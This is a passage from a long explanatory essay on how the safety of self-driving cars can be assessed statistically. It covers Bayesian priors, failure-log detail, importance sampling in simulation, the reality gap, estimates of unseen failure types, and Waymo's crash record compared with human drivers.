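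The smaller figure of 69 million miles only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. Nearly all the confidence comes from whatever justified the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system might justify it. The backup would do little more than bring the car to a safe stop and wouldn't depend on machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) add in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor could look up how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved after long use to be free of safety faults.

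A backup of this kind would help with some failures, such as an imminent collision with an object that its own sensors detect. But it is doubtful that it could justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian did so while carrying out a safe-stop manoeuvre. Also, the failure probabilities of the backup and the main system can be multiplied only if the two fail independently, which Butler and Finelli showed is hard to establish. In one of their examples, two programs each fail once per 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail together about once per 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once per 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. In an experiment with less reliable software, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million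 inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. But their method can estimate how much driving the missing knowledge would replace. If a model of error could raise an assessor's initial confidence from 10% to 90%, it would reduce the fatality-free driving required by about 400 million miles.

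After a single death, the assessor who needed 69 million miles needs about 1.6 billion for the same claim. In the least favourable prior, a car that meets its target is now nearly perfect, with one death per $10^{15}$ miles, so even one death is strong evidence that the car misses its target. The 1.6 billion figure depends heavily on this best achievable rate, which the assessor may have chosen rather casually. If the best achievable car caused one death per $10^{11}$ miles instead, the requirement would drop to about 710 million. Both requirements are well above the 435 million miles of the simpler calculation.

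### When the log does not record what went wrong

Kizito Salako, who worked on both of those papers, has since found a problem with how the method counts failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor inside a self-driving car that either allows each manoeuvre the main software proposes or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening when there was no danger or by allowing something dangerous. A detailed log records which error occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor was wrong.

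In the main example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor errs in no more than about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a weaker claim. The kind of log makes no difference until the monitor makes its first error. That error lowers the assessor's confidence, and the assessor then has to work out how many further correct decisions would restore it.

After an error, an assessor with a detailed log can need far more correct decisions to regain confidence than the seemingly manageable number a coarse log suggests. For a monitor that had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its error, the assessor with the detailed log needs roughly 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. This figure assumes the assessor has grounds to think that neither kind of error could be rarer than one in $10^{15}$ decisions. An assessor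 with grounds only for a minimum on the combined rate of the two kinds can never regain confidence, however long the monitor then runs without a mistake.

This happens because nearly all of a good monitor's few errors might be of one kind. Suppose a monitor that meets its target almost never errs except by intervening needlessly. If the monitor being assessed then misses a danger, an assessor who knows what kind of error it made has very strong evidence that it does not meet the target. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred will treat it as one of the errors that good monitors occasionally make. Both assessors have used the most pessimistic prior available to them, yet the one with less information ends up more confident in the monitor. Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions dangerously optimistic.

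If an existing log doesn't label its errors by type, the assessor works out the lowest justified confidence for every combination of errors that could make up the total, and accepts only the smallest result. Two unlabelled errors require three calculations: both needless interventions, both missed dangers, or one of each. This method is safe, but the result may be too low to support any claim.

These figures describe a monitor's decisions and can't be converted into miles or deaths. The reliability targets are illustrative, and the analysis assumes that someone can label each error correctly, which is often hard. After the monitor makes a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. The effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers, though, and a whole car can go wrong in many more than two ways.

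Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who is not certain that successive decisions are independent. Error-free decisions increase the guaranteed confidence at first, but if any doubt about independence remains, that confidence eventually falls towards zero as the error-free record grows. The stronger the initial belief in independence, the later the decline begins. It happens because a very long run without errors may simply be a long spell of easy conditions, and the longer the run, the better that explanation fits compared with steady good performance. Such spells are quite plausible for a fleet that drives the same streets every day with the same software.

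Public records of self-driving cars are mostly coarse logs. Saripalli complained in 2018 that California's annual reports recorded how often a human had to take over from the software but not what the car was doing at the time. The Austin school district's count of illegally passed buses was just as coarse, since it combined a software fault with at least one remote worker's mistake. To keep a log detailed enough for a cautious count, a company needs a list of the distinct ways its cars fail and a reliable way to assign each incident to one. That list is the first part of a model of error, which the outcomes-only approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

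## Can sampled scenarios and simulation replace those miles?

Most of the miles in a fleet's record are uneventful, like an hour spent following another car along a quiet motorway, and an assessor learns almost nothing from them. To skip those miles, testers pick out moments when something could go wrong, stage them on a track or in simulation, and use the results to estimate how the car would do in ordinary traffic. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that incidents per mile can be a superficial measure, and that what matters is how many conflicts a car met and how each one ended.

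### Building a scenario

Engineers call such a staged moment a scenario. Its static part covers the road layout, the signs and the number of other vehicles, and its dynamic part covers how everything moves. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the car under test approaches a main road where it must give way, while another vehicle comes along the main road at a constant speed. The tester can turn this one scenario into thousands of test cases by varying each vehicle's speed and its distance from the point where their paths meet. A program then checks each run for collisions and, in some methods, for broken traffic rules.

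Testers can take scenarios from data, such as maps, crash reports and dashcam recordings, or experts can list the basic types of junction and manoeuvre and combine them systematically. Data show what happens on roads, but rare layouts are easy to miss. The ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so a car following random routes will seldom meet one. Crash reports mostly describe how human drivers crash. Experts can include as many roundabouts as they like, but they will miss any scenario they don't think of.

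Engineers can run the same test case in several ways. They can connect the driving software to a simulated world, feed simulated sensor readings to the car's real computer, or put a real car on an empty track with virtual traffic. A track with physical obstacles is the most realistic option, but it is the slowest, and dangerous scenarios are hardest to stage safely there.

A test is useful only if a good car can pass it and a bad car might fail. If a car reaches a green light without needing to change speed, passing the test doesn't show whether it noticed the light. A simulated driver may also swerve so suddenly that no car could avoid a collision. Li and colleagues cite a manual review in which the simulated other drivers were to blame for 151 of the 192 crashes produced by one automatic test generator.

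### A rate or a list

Testers can choose test cases at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, or search for cases that make the car fail. Random sampling gives an estimate of a failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) frames safety testing as estimating the probability that a car gets dangerously close to a collision in ordinary traffic, rather than trying to prove that it always behaves correctly.

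Random sampling in a simulator suffers from the same problem as driving on roads, because nearly every run is uneventful. If failures have probability $\mu$ per run and the tester wants a relative error of $\epsilon$, the number of runs required is about

$$n \approx \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\epsilon^2}.$$

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a tester needs about 10 million runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to within 1%. Serious failures are far rarer, so estimating their probability that precisely would take even more runs.

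A search finds failures much faster. One common method takes two scenarios in which the car nearly crashed, combines their settings and tests the result. This is very useful to engineers, because they can fix the failures it finds. But they can infer little about the car's failure rate from the number of failures found. The failures may also be nearly identical. Li and colleagues report that one generator produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in a crash, but those 52 included only four distinct cases. The others differed in details that should not have affected the car's driving.

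### Importance sampling

Statisticians have a way to get a rate from tests that concentrate on danger. In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur, and then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Let $P(x)$ be the real frequency of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ the frequency with which the tester draws it, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The car's failure rate is

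$$\mu = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The second form is the average, over situations drawn with frequency $q$, of each result multiplied by its real frequency divided by its sampling frequency. After $n$ runs, the tester's estimate is therefore

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

Suppose another vehicle cuts in very closely in one of every 10,000 encounters. A tester includes a close cut-in in half of all runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 1/5,000. If the car fails in 10 of the 500 close cut-ins among 1,000 runs, these failures contribute 10 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or two in a million, to its estimated failure rate per encounter. Sampling ordinary traffic would take about 5 million encounters to produce ten such failures.

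The best-known use of the method on a car came from Henry Liu's test centre, Mcity, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues. The study made the cover of *Nature* on 23 March 2023, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from CCAT, a research centre that helped to fund it. Earlier work, such as *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), had also aimed to find failure modes and estimate their rates. Feng, Sun and colleagues wanted a method that would work for longer drives among many vehicles.

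The researchers filled a simulator with virtual drivers who behaved as real ones do in traffic data. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them do something awkward, such as cutting in, more often than a real driver would. To correct for this, they divided each manoeuvre's real probability by its sampling probability and weighted each run by the product of these ratios. Nearly all driving is uneventful and would have swamped the useful examples, so they trained the network only on the critical moments. In one comparison, this meant discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

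In 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed about once in 6 million runs among ordinary virtual drivers and about once in 300 among the awkward ones. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the team needed about 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million. They then put a real Lincoln, running open-source driving software, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

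Feng and colleagues showed that importance sampling can work on a real car, but only for the dangers they chose to vary. They mention a scheme that divides driving scenarios into six layers, and they varied two, road geometry and moving objects. They left out signs and rules, temporary changes to the road, weather and digital information. Waymo's closed freeway lanes were temporary changes, so adding more difficult virtual drivers could not have exposed that fault. The tracks also had no physical vehicles for the Lincoln's sensors to detect, so the runs were a weak test of whether it would detect real ones.

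### The failures a search never reaches

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the tester has some chance of drawing every situation in which the car could fail.

Suppose a car has two faults. It fails when a motorcycle cuts in closely on a wet road, which happens in 1 of every million encounters, and when it comes up behind a street sweeper with the sun low ahead, which happens in 1 of every 100,000. The true failure rate is therefore 11 in a million encounters. The testers start from crash reports, find the motorcycle fault, and make that situation half of their 10,000 runs, but none of the runs includes a street sweeper.

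Each motorcycle failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. About 5,000 of them occur, so the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} \approx \frac{5{,}000 \times 0.000002}{10{,}000} = 1 \text{ in a million}.$$

The usual standard error formula gives about 1% of that value, so the testers will report one failure per million encounters, give or take 2%, when the true rate is eleven times higher. More runs of the same kind will shrink the reported error without moving the estimate towards the true rate.

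Giving the sampler a tiny chance of drawing the street sweeper doesn't help much. If that chance is one in a billion per run, only about one in 100,000 such experiments will include it. There, the single failure will have a weight of 10,000, and the testers will conclude that the car fails in practically every encounter. The average over all the experiments is correct, so the method is statistically unbiased, but a tester who runs one experiment will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

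The lack of an accepted model of machine error does the most harm when testers choose which scenarios to sample. *A behavior driven approach* states that the ideal sample is drawn from real traffic, restricted to the cases in which the failure occurs. To sample perfectly, a tester would therefore have to know where the failures are. An engineer testing a brake can come close because the causes of failure are known. A tester of an ADS can concentrate on the dangers that people recognise and the failures already found, but has no principled way to tell whether some other failure is more common.

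Plain random sampling can partly check the testers' estimate. In 300,000 simulated encounters drawn from ordinary traffic, the car in the example would fail about three times, while the estimate implies 0.3 failures. Feng and colleagues found that one way of training their virtual drivers led to a test that underestimated the car's crash rate, even though the training produced more and more crashes, which looked like progress. They could tell because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. For a car that fails a thousand times less often, the same check would take a thousand times as many runs, and the simulated traffic would also have to include street sweepers.

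### An upper bound, at a price

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this kind of error can go undetected and demonstrated it on a simple problem with two failure regions. A common method that found only one of the regions gave an answer about 50% too low, while its reported error was below 5%. A second method, which does not use weights, gave an answer 30% to 40% too low.

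They proposed to estimate a ceiling on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. The tester runs a first batch of cases and records which ones the car passed.
2. The tester assumes that a car that passes a case will also pass any case that is milder in every respect. If the car coped when the vehicle ahead braked hard at a short distance, it will cope with gentler braking at a greater distance.
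3. Every case not covered by that assumption counts as a failure, whether or not the car would really fail. A neural network draws a smooth boundary around these cases, set so that it never leaves any of them out.
4. The tester uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged failure region. Its shape is known, so a computer can find all the places where sampling has to concentrate.

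The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the car's failure rate. Some sampling error remains, but the tester can control it. If the first batch is poor, the bound will be too high to be useful, but that is much safer than an estimate that is too low.

Arief and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car following a human-driven car for 60 seconds, during which the lead car's acceleration changed randomly 15 times. Plain random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, but their method gave both an upper and a lower bound on the crash rate. They calculated that in one version of the problem, about 1,000 runs would be enough to assess whether the rate was below one in 100 million.

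The guarantee holds only if the tester knows how often each situation occurs, and if those frequencies follow a bell curve or something similar, in which extreme values are very rare. The simulator must also be accurate. Most importantly, the car must never fail a case that is milder than one it has passed. That was a reasonable assumption for the car in the experiment, which followed a standard formula for keeping its distance. The method depends on this assumption, but nobody has established that it holds for a learned driving system.

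### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

Li and colleagues tested that assumption on eight openly available driving systems. They call a system "rational" if passing a hard case means it will also pass easier ones. Four of the systems had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the other four relied on a trained network for most of the job. The scenarios were merging, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs or traffic lights.

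Five of the eight systems failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. All four trained systems did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the affected scenarios, and one modular system did so in 3.9% of lane changes. Peng warned in 2019 that such gaps might exist, and Li and colleagues later found them in systems of this kind.

Many methods also assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely would do so again if it started from any point along the way. That assumption failed even more often, with inconsistent braking in seven of the eight systems. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second (99 km/h) than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 metres per second. Another system accelerated safely through an intersection ahead of an oncoming vehicle, but when the testers restarted it from a point on that path, it accelerated more gently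 and the other vehicle hit it.

Restarting a system in the middle of a manoeuvre is slightly unfair, because software that tracks objects over time loses its recent history, and a real car never starts a drive already moving at 99 km/h. The tests also ran in simulators, and commercial robotaxi software may be much more consistent. The most frequent failures were near the limit of what was possible, where a car pulled out when it should have waited. Testers who concentrate on hard cases would have found those failures but missed the ones in easier cases. A 2% gap in an easy and common situation may matter more on the road than a 50% gap in a nearly impossible one.

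Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently get strong enough guarantees from testing driving systems, and they recommend designing the systems to be rational and consistent from the start. If a developer managed this, a few tests at the limit of difficulty would cover everything milder, as they do for brakes. This would be harder to achieve for perception, because there is no obvious way to rank a pedestrian in a hat as milder or more extreme than one without.

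### Does the simulator match the road?

Every simulator result also depends on how well the simulator matches real roads, sensors and people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and describes two ways they can mislead testers. If the simulated world is too easy, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. Other errors in the simulation can produce failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers waste time repairing them.

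In some studies, failures found in simulation only partly reappeared on a physical vehicle. In others, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. About three-quarters of the 235 studies reviewed try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, usually by making traffic, scenery or sensor images more realistic. Only 61 measured more than one of the things that could differ, such as what the sensors detect, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether it crashes. Even those measurements do not establish which differences would turn a pass into a failure. A person cannot judge this by how realistic a simulated street looks, because obvious flaws may not affect the car, and a convincing scene may still lack a reflection that would confuse a sensor.

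How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports practitioners saying that a simulator good enough for checking a car's planning could still be unsuitable for checking its perception. They also said that newer techniques, including learned models of the driving environment, can reduce the gap between simulation and reality but not remove it. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared four kinds of test: software in a simulator, a vehicle connected to a simulator, mixed reality (real and virtual surroundings combined), and real driving. The first two simplified the vehicle's movement and sensing in important ways, while mixed reality made the sensing more realistic without making the tests dangerous. Some failures that occurred in one kind of test did not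 occur in another.

Simulator errors are a particular problem for importance sampling, because the result depends on the real frequencies $P(x)$ as well as on the car's simulated behaviour. If close cut-ins are three times as common on real roads as in the tester's data, the failures they cause will also be three times as common as estimated. More runs cannot correct this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the simulated failure rate.

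Developers can measure the gap by running the same cases in simulation and in reality and comparing the outcomes. As with Peng's 30 cut-ins, agreement in 30 randomly drawn cases would rule out only a disagreement rate above about 9.5%. That may be good enough for planning a repair, but it is far too weak to support a claim about one failure in a million. Agreement on easy cases is also weak evidence of agreement on hard ones, which nobody wants to stage with real people.

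A simulator can be accurate in everything it includes and still leave out the cause of a failure. A perfect simulation of the school bus, the street and the sensors in Austin would have missed the remote worker's wrong answer unless someone had thought to simulate the worker too.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Testers can't list the failure modes that they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose a developer keeps a log of surprises, meaning situations that its engineers had not predicted, and sorts them into types. After 200 surprises, 60 are of types that have appeared exactly once. The next surprise will then be of a new type with a probability of about

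$$\frac{60}{200} = 30\%.$$

If one surprise were removed from the log, it would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if its type appeared only once. That is true of 60 of the 200 surprises. The next surprise is in much the same position, so the chance that it will be of a new type is about 60 in 200, or 30%. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It requires no theory of why the surprises happen, so it is well suited to a machine without a model of error.

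With 200 surprises, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. The Austin school-bus violations were all one type when sorted by what people could see, but at least two when sorted by cause. Finer sorting usually raises the share seen once. Repairs also distort the count, because a type that the developer fixes after its first appearance cannot appear again. The log should therefore record unexpected situations even when the car handles them well. The record of unpredicted situations that London and Danks wanted from developers would serve this purpose.

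The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous the next new type will be. But a regulator could use it to judge whether a list of scenarios is nearly complete. If 2% of the surprises in a large log are of types seen once, more driving on the same roads will add little to the list, but if 80% are, the list is far from complete.

### When fixing surprises one by one stalls

Koopman's 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* argues that developers may not be able to make a car safe enough by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Whether this works depends on how often each type of surprise occurs. The distribution has a heavy tail when very rare types are so numerous that together they make up a large share of all surprises.

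Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In both, a new fleet meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and engineers permanently fix each type of surprise the first time it appears. The first case has 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. At Waymo's late-2025 pace, a fleet would cover the distances in the table in about one year and five years, respectively.

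| Miles driven, with every surprise fixed | Miles between surprises, 100 types | Miles between surprises, 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 500 million | 148 million | 1.005 million |

In the second world, the engineers fix about 500 faults in five years, but the car is only half a percent better. Each repair works, but almost none of the situations that caused the faults would have come up again soon. Simulation doesn't easily solve this, because someone has to think of a surprise before simulating it.

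The two worlds look the same on the day the fleet starts, but a log of surprises would soon distinguish them. After 100 million miles in the first world, about 37% of the logged surprises would be of types seen only once, compared with 99.9% in the second.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether surprises come mainly from situations that recur often or from a large number of rare ones. Waymo's falling crash rate suggests that many of the situations that cause ordinary crashes recur often enough for engineers to find and fix them. The closures and traffic officers in its recalls suggest that there are also many rarer ones. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini's data showed that large conventional programs can have heavy tails. Koopman concluded that developers should not rely on cataloguing surprises, and that a car must also detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe there.

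His argument is strongest if every type of surprise needs its own fix. A learned system may do better, because training it to obey one kind of improvised road closure might also teach it to oby others, including some that no engineer has seen. A developer could test this by splitting the types in its log of surprises into two halves, retraining the software on one half, and testing it on the other. If the software handled most of the unseen types, the tail would matter much less than the number of types suggests. If it handled few of them, the developer's fixes would be covering little more than the incidents that prompted them.

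## How far does a fleet's good record carry over to new software and new places?

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads for their record alone to be informative about ordinary injuries. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had more than five times as many injury crashes. An official deciding whether to allow a major software release or expansion to a sixth city needs to know how much of that advantage will carry over.

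### The record to June 2026

The counts below follow from the rates and reductions on Waymo's site. They include every crash in which a driverless Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

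Three crashes is so few that chance alone could easily have made it one or eight. If the human figure is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious injuries and deaths is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on federal crash reports from all American operators, suggests that driverless vehicles are usually the ones hit from behind. In the more severe rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Abrupt braking by driverless vehicles could provoke such crashes, but Jang found no sign of it.

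Waymo's staff produced the figures in the table, using methods from peer-reviewed papers. One of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, compared crash rates for each of eleven crash types when the record was about a fifth of its present length.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The result is based on only 64 crashes,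 so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study, was still a preprint in July. It is an independent analysis of largely the same evidence. The researchers chose their own method, but they took the crashes from reports that operators file with the federal government and the driverless mileage from Waymo.

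Insurance claims are another way to measure a fleet's record. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, which were 88% and 92% fewer, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas.

Outsiders can't make a similar calculation for most other fleets. American companies must report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most don't disclose their mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. It counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate crash rates for either. Tesla's robotaxis present the same problem. For China, *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* collected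 crashes from news reports between 2015 and 2025. It can't substitute for a record of China's robotaxis because it covers cars with low-level automation, and distracted driving contributed to 28.7% of their crashes.

### Building the human benchmark

A human benchmark is the human crash rate that a system's rate is compared with, for matching roads and crash types. Waymo's researchers calculate it by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove in the same counties. They count vehicles instead of crashes because a fleet's own record counts each of its cars that crashes. For every million miles Americans drove in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes, involving a total of 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the crash figure instead of the vehicle figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it was.

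Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while a robotaxi company must report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human crash figure, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. IIHS instead lowered the figure for self-driving cars. Its researchers read 736 reports of crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Both methods need some judgement, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without its correction, compared with 82% with it.

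The choice of roads makes a larger difference. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be badly wrong for both. The company can't make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are generally more common late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving in those hours than the public does, the benchmark is too low and slightly unfair to Waymo.

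The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car. No comparable rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

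Empty cars may be a more serious problem for comparisons of injuries, because they have no passengers to hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of the driverless crashes in the federal files. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied driverless vehicle, 14% of those with an empty one, and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

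These figures allow a rough correction. If every driverless vehicle had carried someone, and the empty ones had then produced injuries as often as the occupied ones did, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Applying that factor to Waymo's record would shrink its reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 72%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The airbag figure is therefore a better measure of how the cars drive.

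Some outcomes, such as whether a vehicle was towed, are unusable even though police databases and federal reports both record them. Operators tow any automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Waymo's record also includes the work of remote staff. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* reports that the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the cars depend on these staff for guidance at construction barriers, temporary roadblocks and accident scenes, and that many of them work in the Philippines. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the public is exposed to the whole service. But the record might not hold if the company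 gave each remote worker twice as many cars to help.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to cause

$$271.3 \times 10^6 \times 1.09 \times 10^{-8} \approx 2.96 \text{ deaths}.$$

At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo car. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal report from September 2025 about a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If that was the only death, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still do this well with a probability of

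$$e^{-2.96}(1 + 2.96) \approx 21\%.$$

If all three crashes in the most serious category were fatal, Waymo's total would match the human total. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, and the company doesn't make that claim from its crash counts. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The human figure of 2.96 is crude. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so the rate at which a vehicle is involved in a death is higher. If the proper benchmark were 50% higher, the chance of seeing at most one death would fall to about 6%. A firm conclusion might then be fairly close, but it would apply only to the average of all the software the fleet has ever used.

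Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. But all the crashes came from human driving, so the test couldn't include a death that only a machine would cause.

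### What a change does to the record

Waymo's total combines years of software releases. The company says, correctly, that splitting it up would leave too few crashes in each part, but its successive reports allow a rough check on whether newer software has done worse. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles and again at 271 million, so the latest 100 million miles must have been about as good as the earlier ones. Software updates have evidently not worsened the average injury rate, even though one of them caused the cars to pass stopped school buses.

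Sensors are changing too. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, which relies on company figures, Waymo's sixth-generation equipment has about 42% fewer sensors than the fifth and entered driverless service in February 2026. The fleet passed 200 million miles in the same month, so nearly three-quarters of its record predates the new sensors' service. Waymo says the new sensors perform better, which may well be right. But a camera with a different view changes what the driving software receives, and the old miles can't show how well the software handles that change.

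Atlanta provides a small test of whether results carry over to another city. Waymo's cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across the other four cities. At that rate, they would have had about six injury crashes in Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, and they had seven. Seven crashes are too few to rule out a rate twice as high as predicted, but the agreement is still encouraging. Waymo's injury rate also varies less across the five cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, than the human rate, which differs by a factor of more than three. However, the crash rate in other cities could not have predicted that a Waymo car would drive round a school bus in Atlanta.

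The record contains almost no evidence for predicting how the cars would perform on freeways or in snow. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company says its freeway mileage is too small to analyse separately. None of its five cities gets much snow. Good results from another hundred million miles in Phoenix would not fill either gap.

### Discarding the old miles or pooling them

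One strict response is to discard the old record whenever anything important changes. For injury crashes, a fleet could build a new record quickly. At four million miles a week, a release that reached the whole fleet at once would cover enough distance in its first week for human drivers to have about 15 injury crashes. If the cars had only three, the probability of such a good result from a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be about one in 5,000. For deaths the policy is unworkable, because the fleet would need well over a year on unchanged software to drive the 275 million fatality-free miles in the RAND calculation. If every change counted as important, the fleet would also have to start over after a corrected spelling on the passenger's screen or the addition of one more suburb of Phoenix.

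The opposite policy, pooling all the data, can hide a large deterioration. Suppose an update doubled the injury crash rate and stayed on the cars for four weeks. The fleet would have about 22 injury crashes in that time instead of 11, but its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers, measured over its whole history, would fall only from 82% to 81%. Even in those four weeks alone, the cars would have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. To catch the change, someone would have to compare the new release with the previous one rather than with human drivers.

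Insurers already have a compromise between these extremes, called credibility weighting. For a city with its own crash rate $r$ in a fleet with average rate $\bar{r}$, the estimate is

$$\hat{r} = Z\,r + (1 - Z)\,\bar{r},$$

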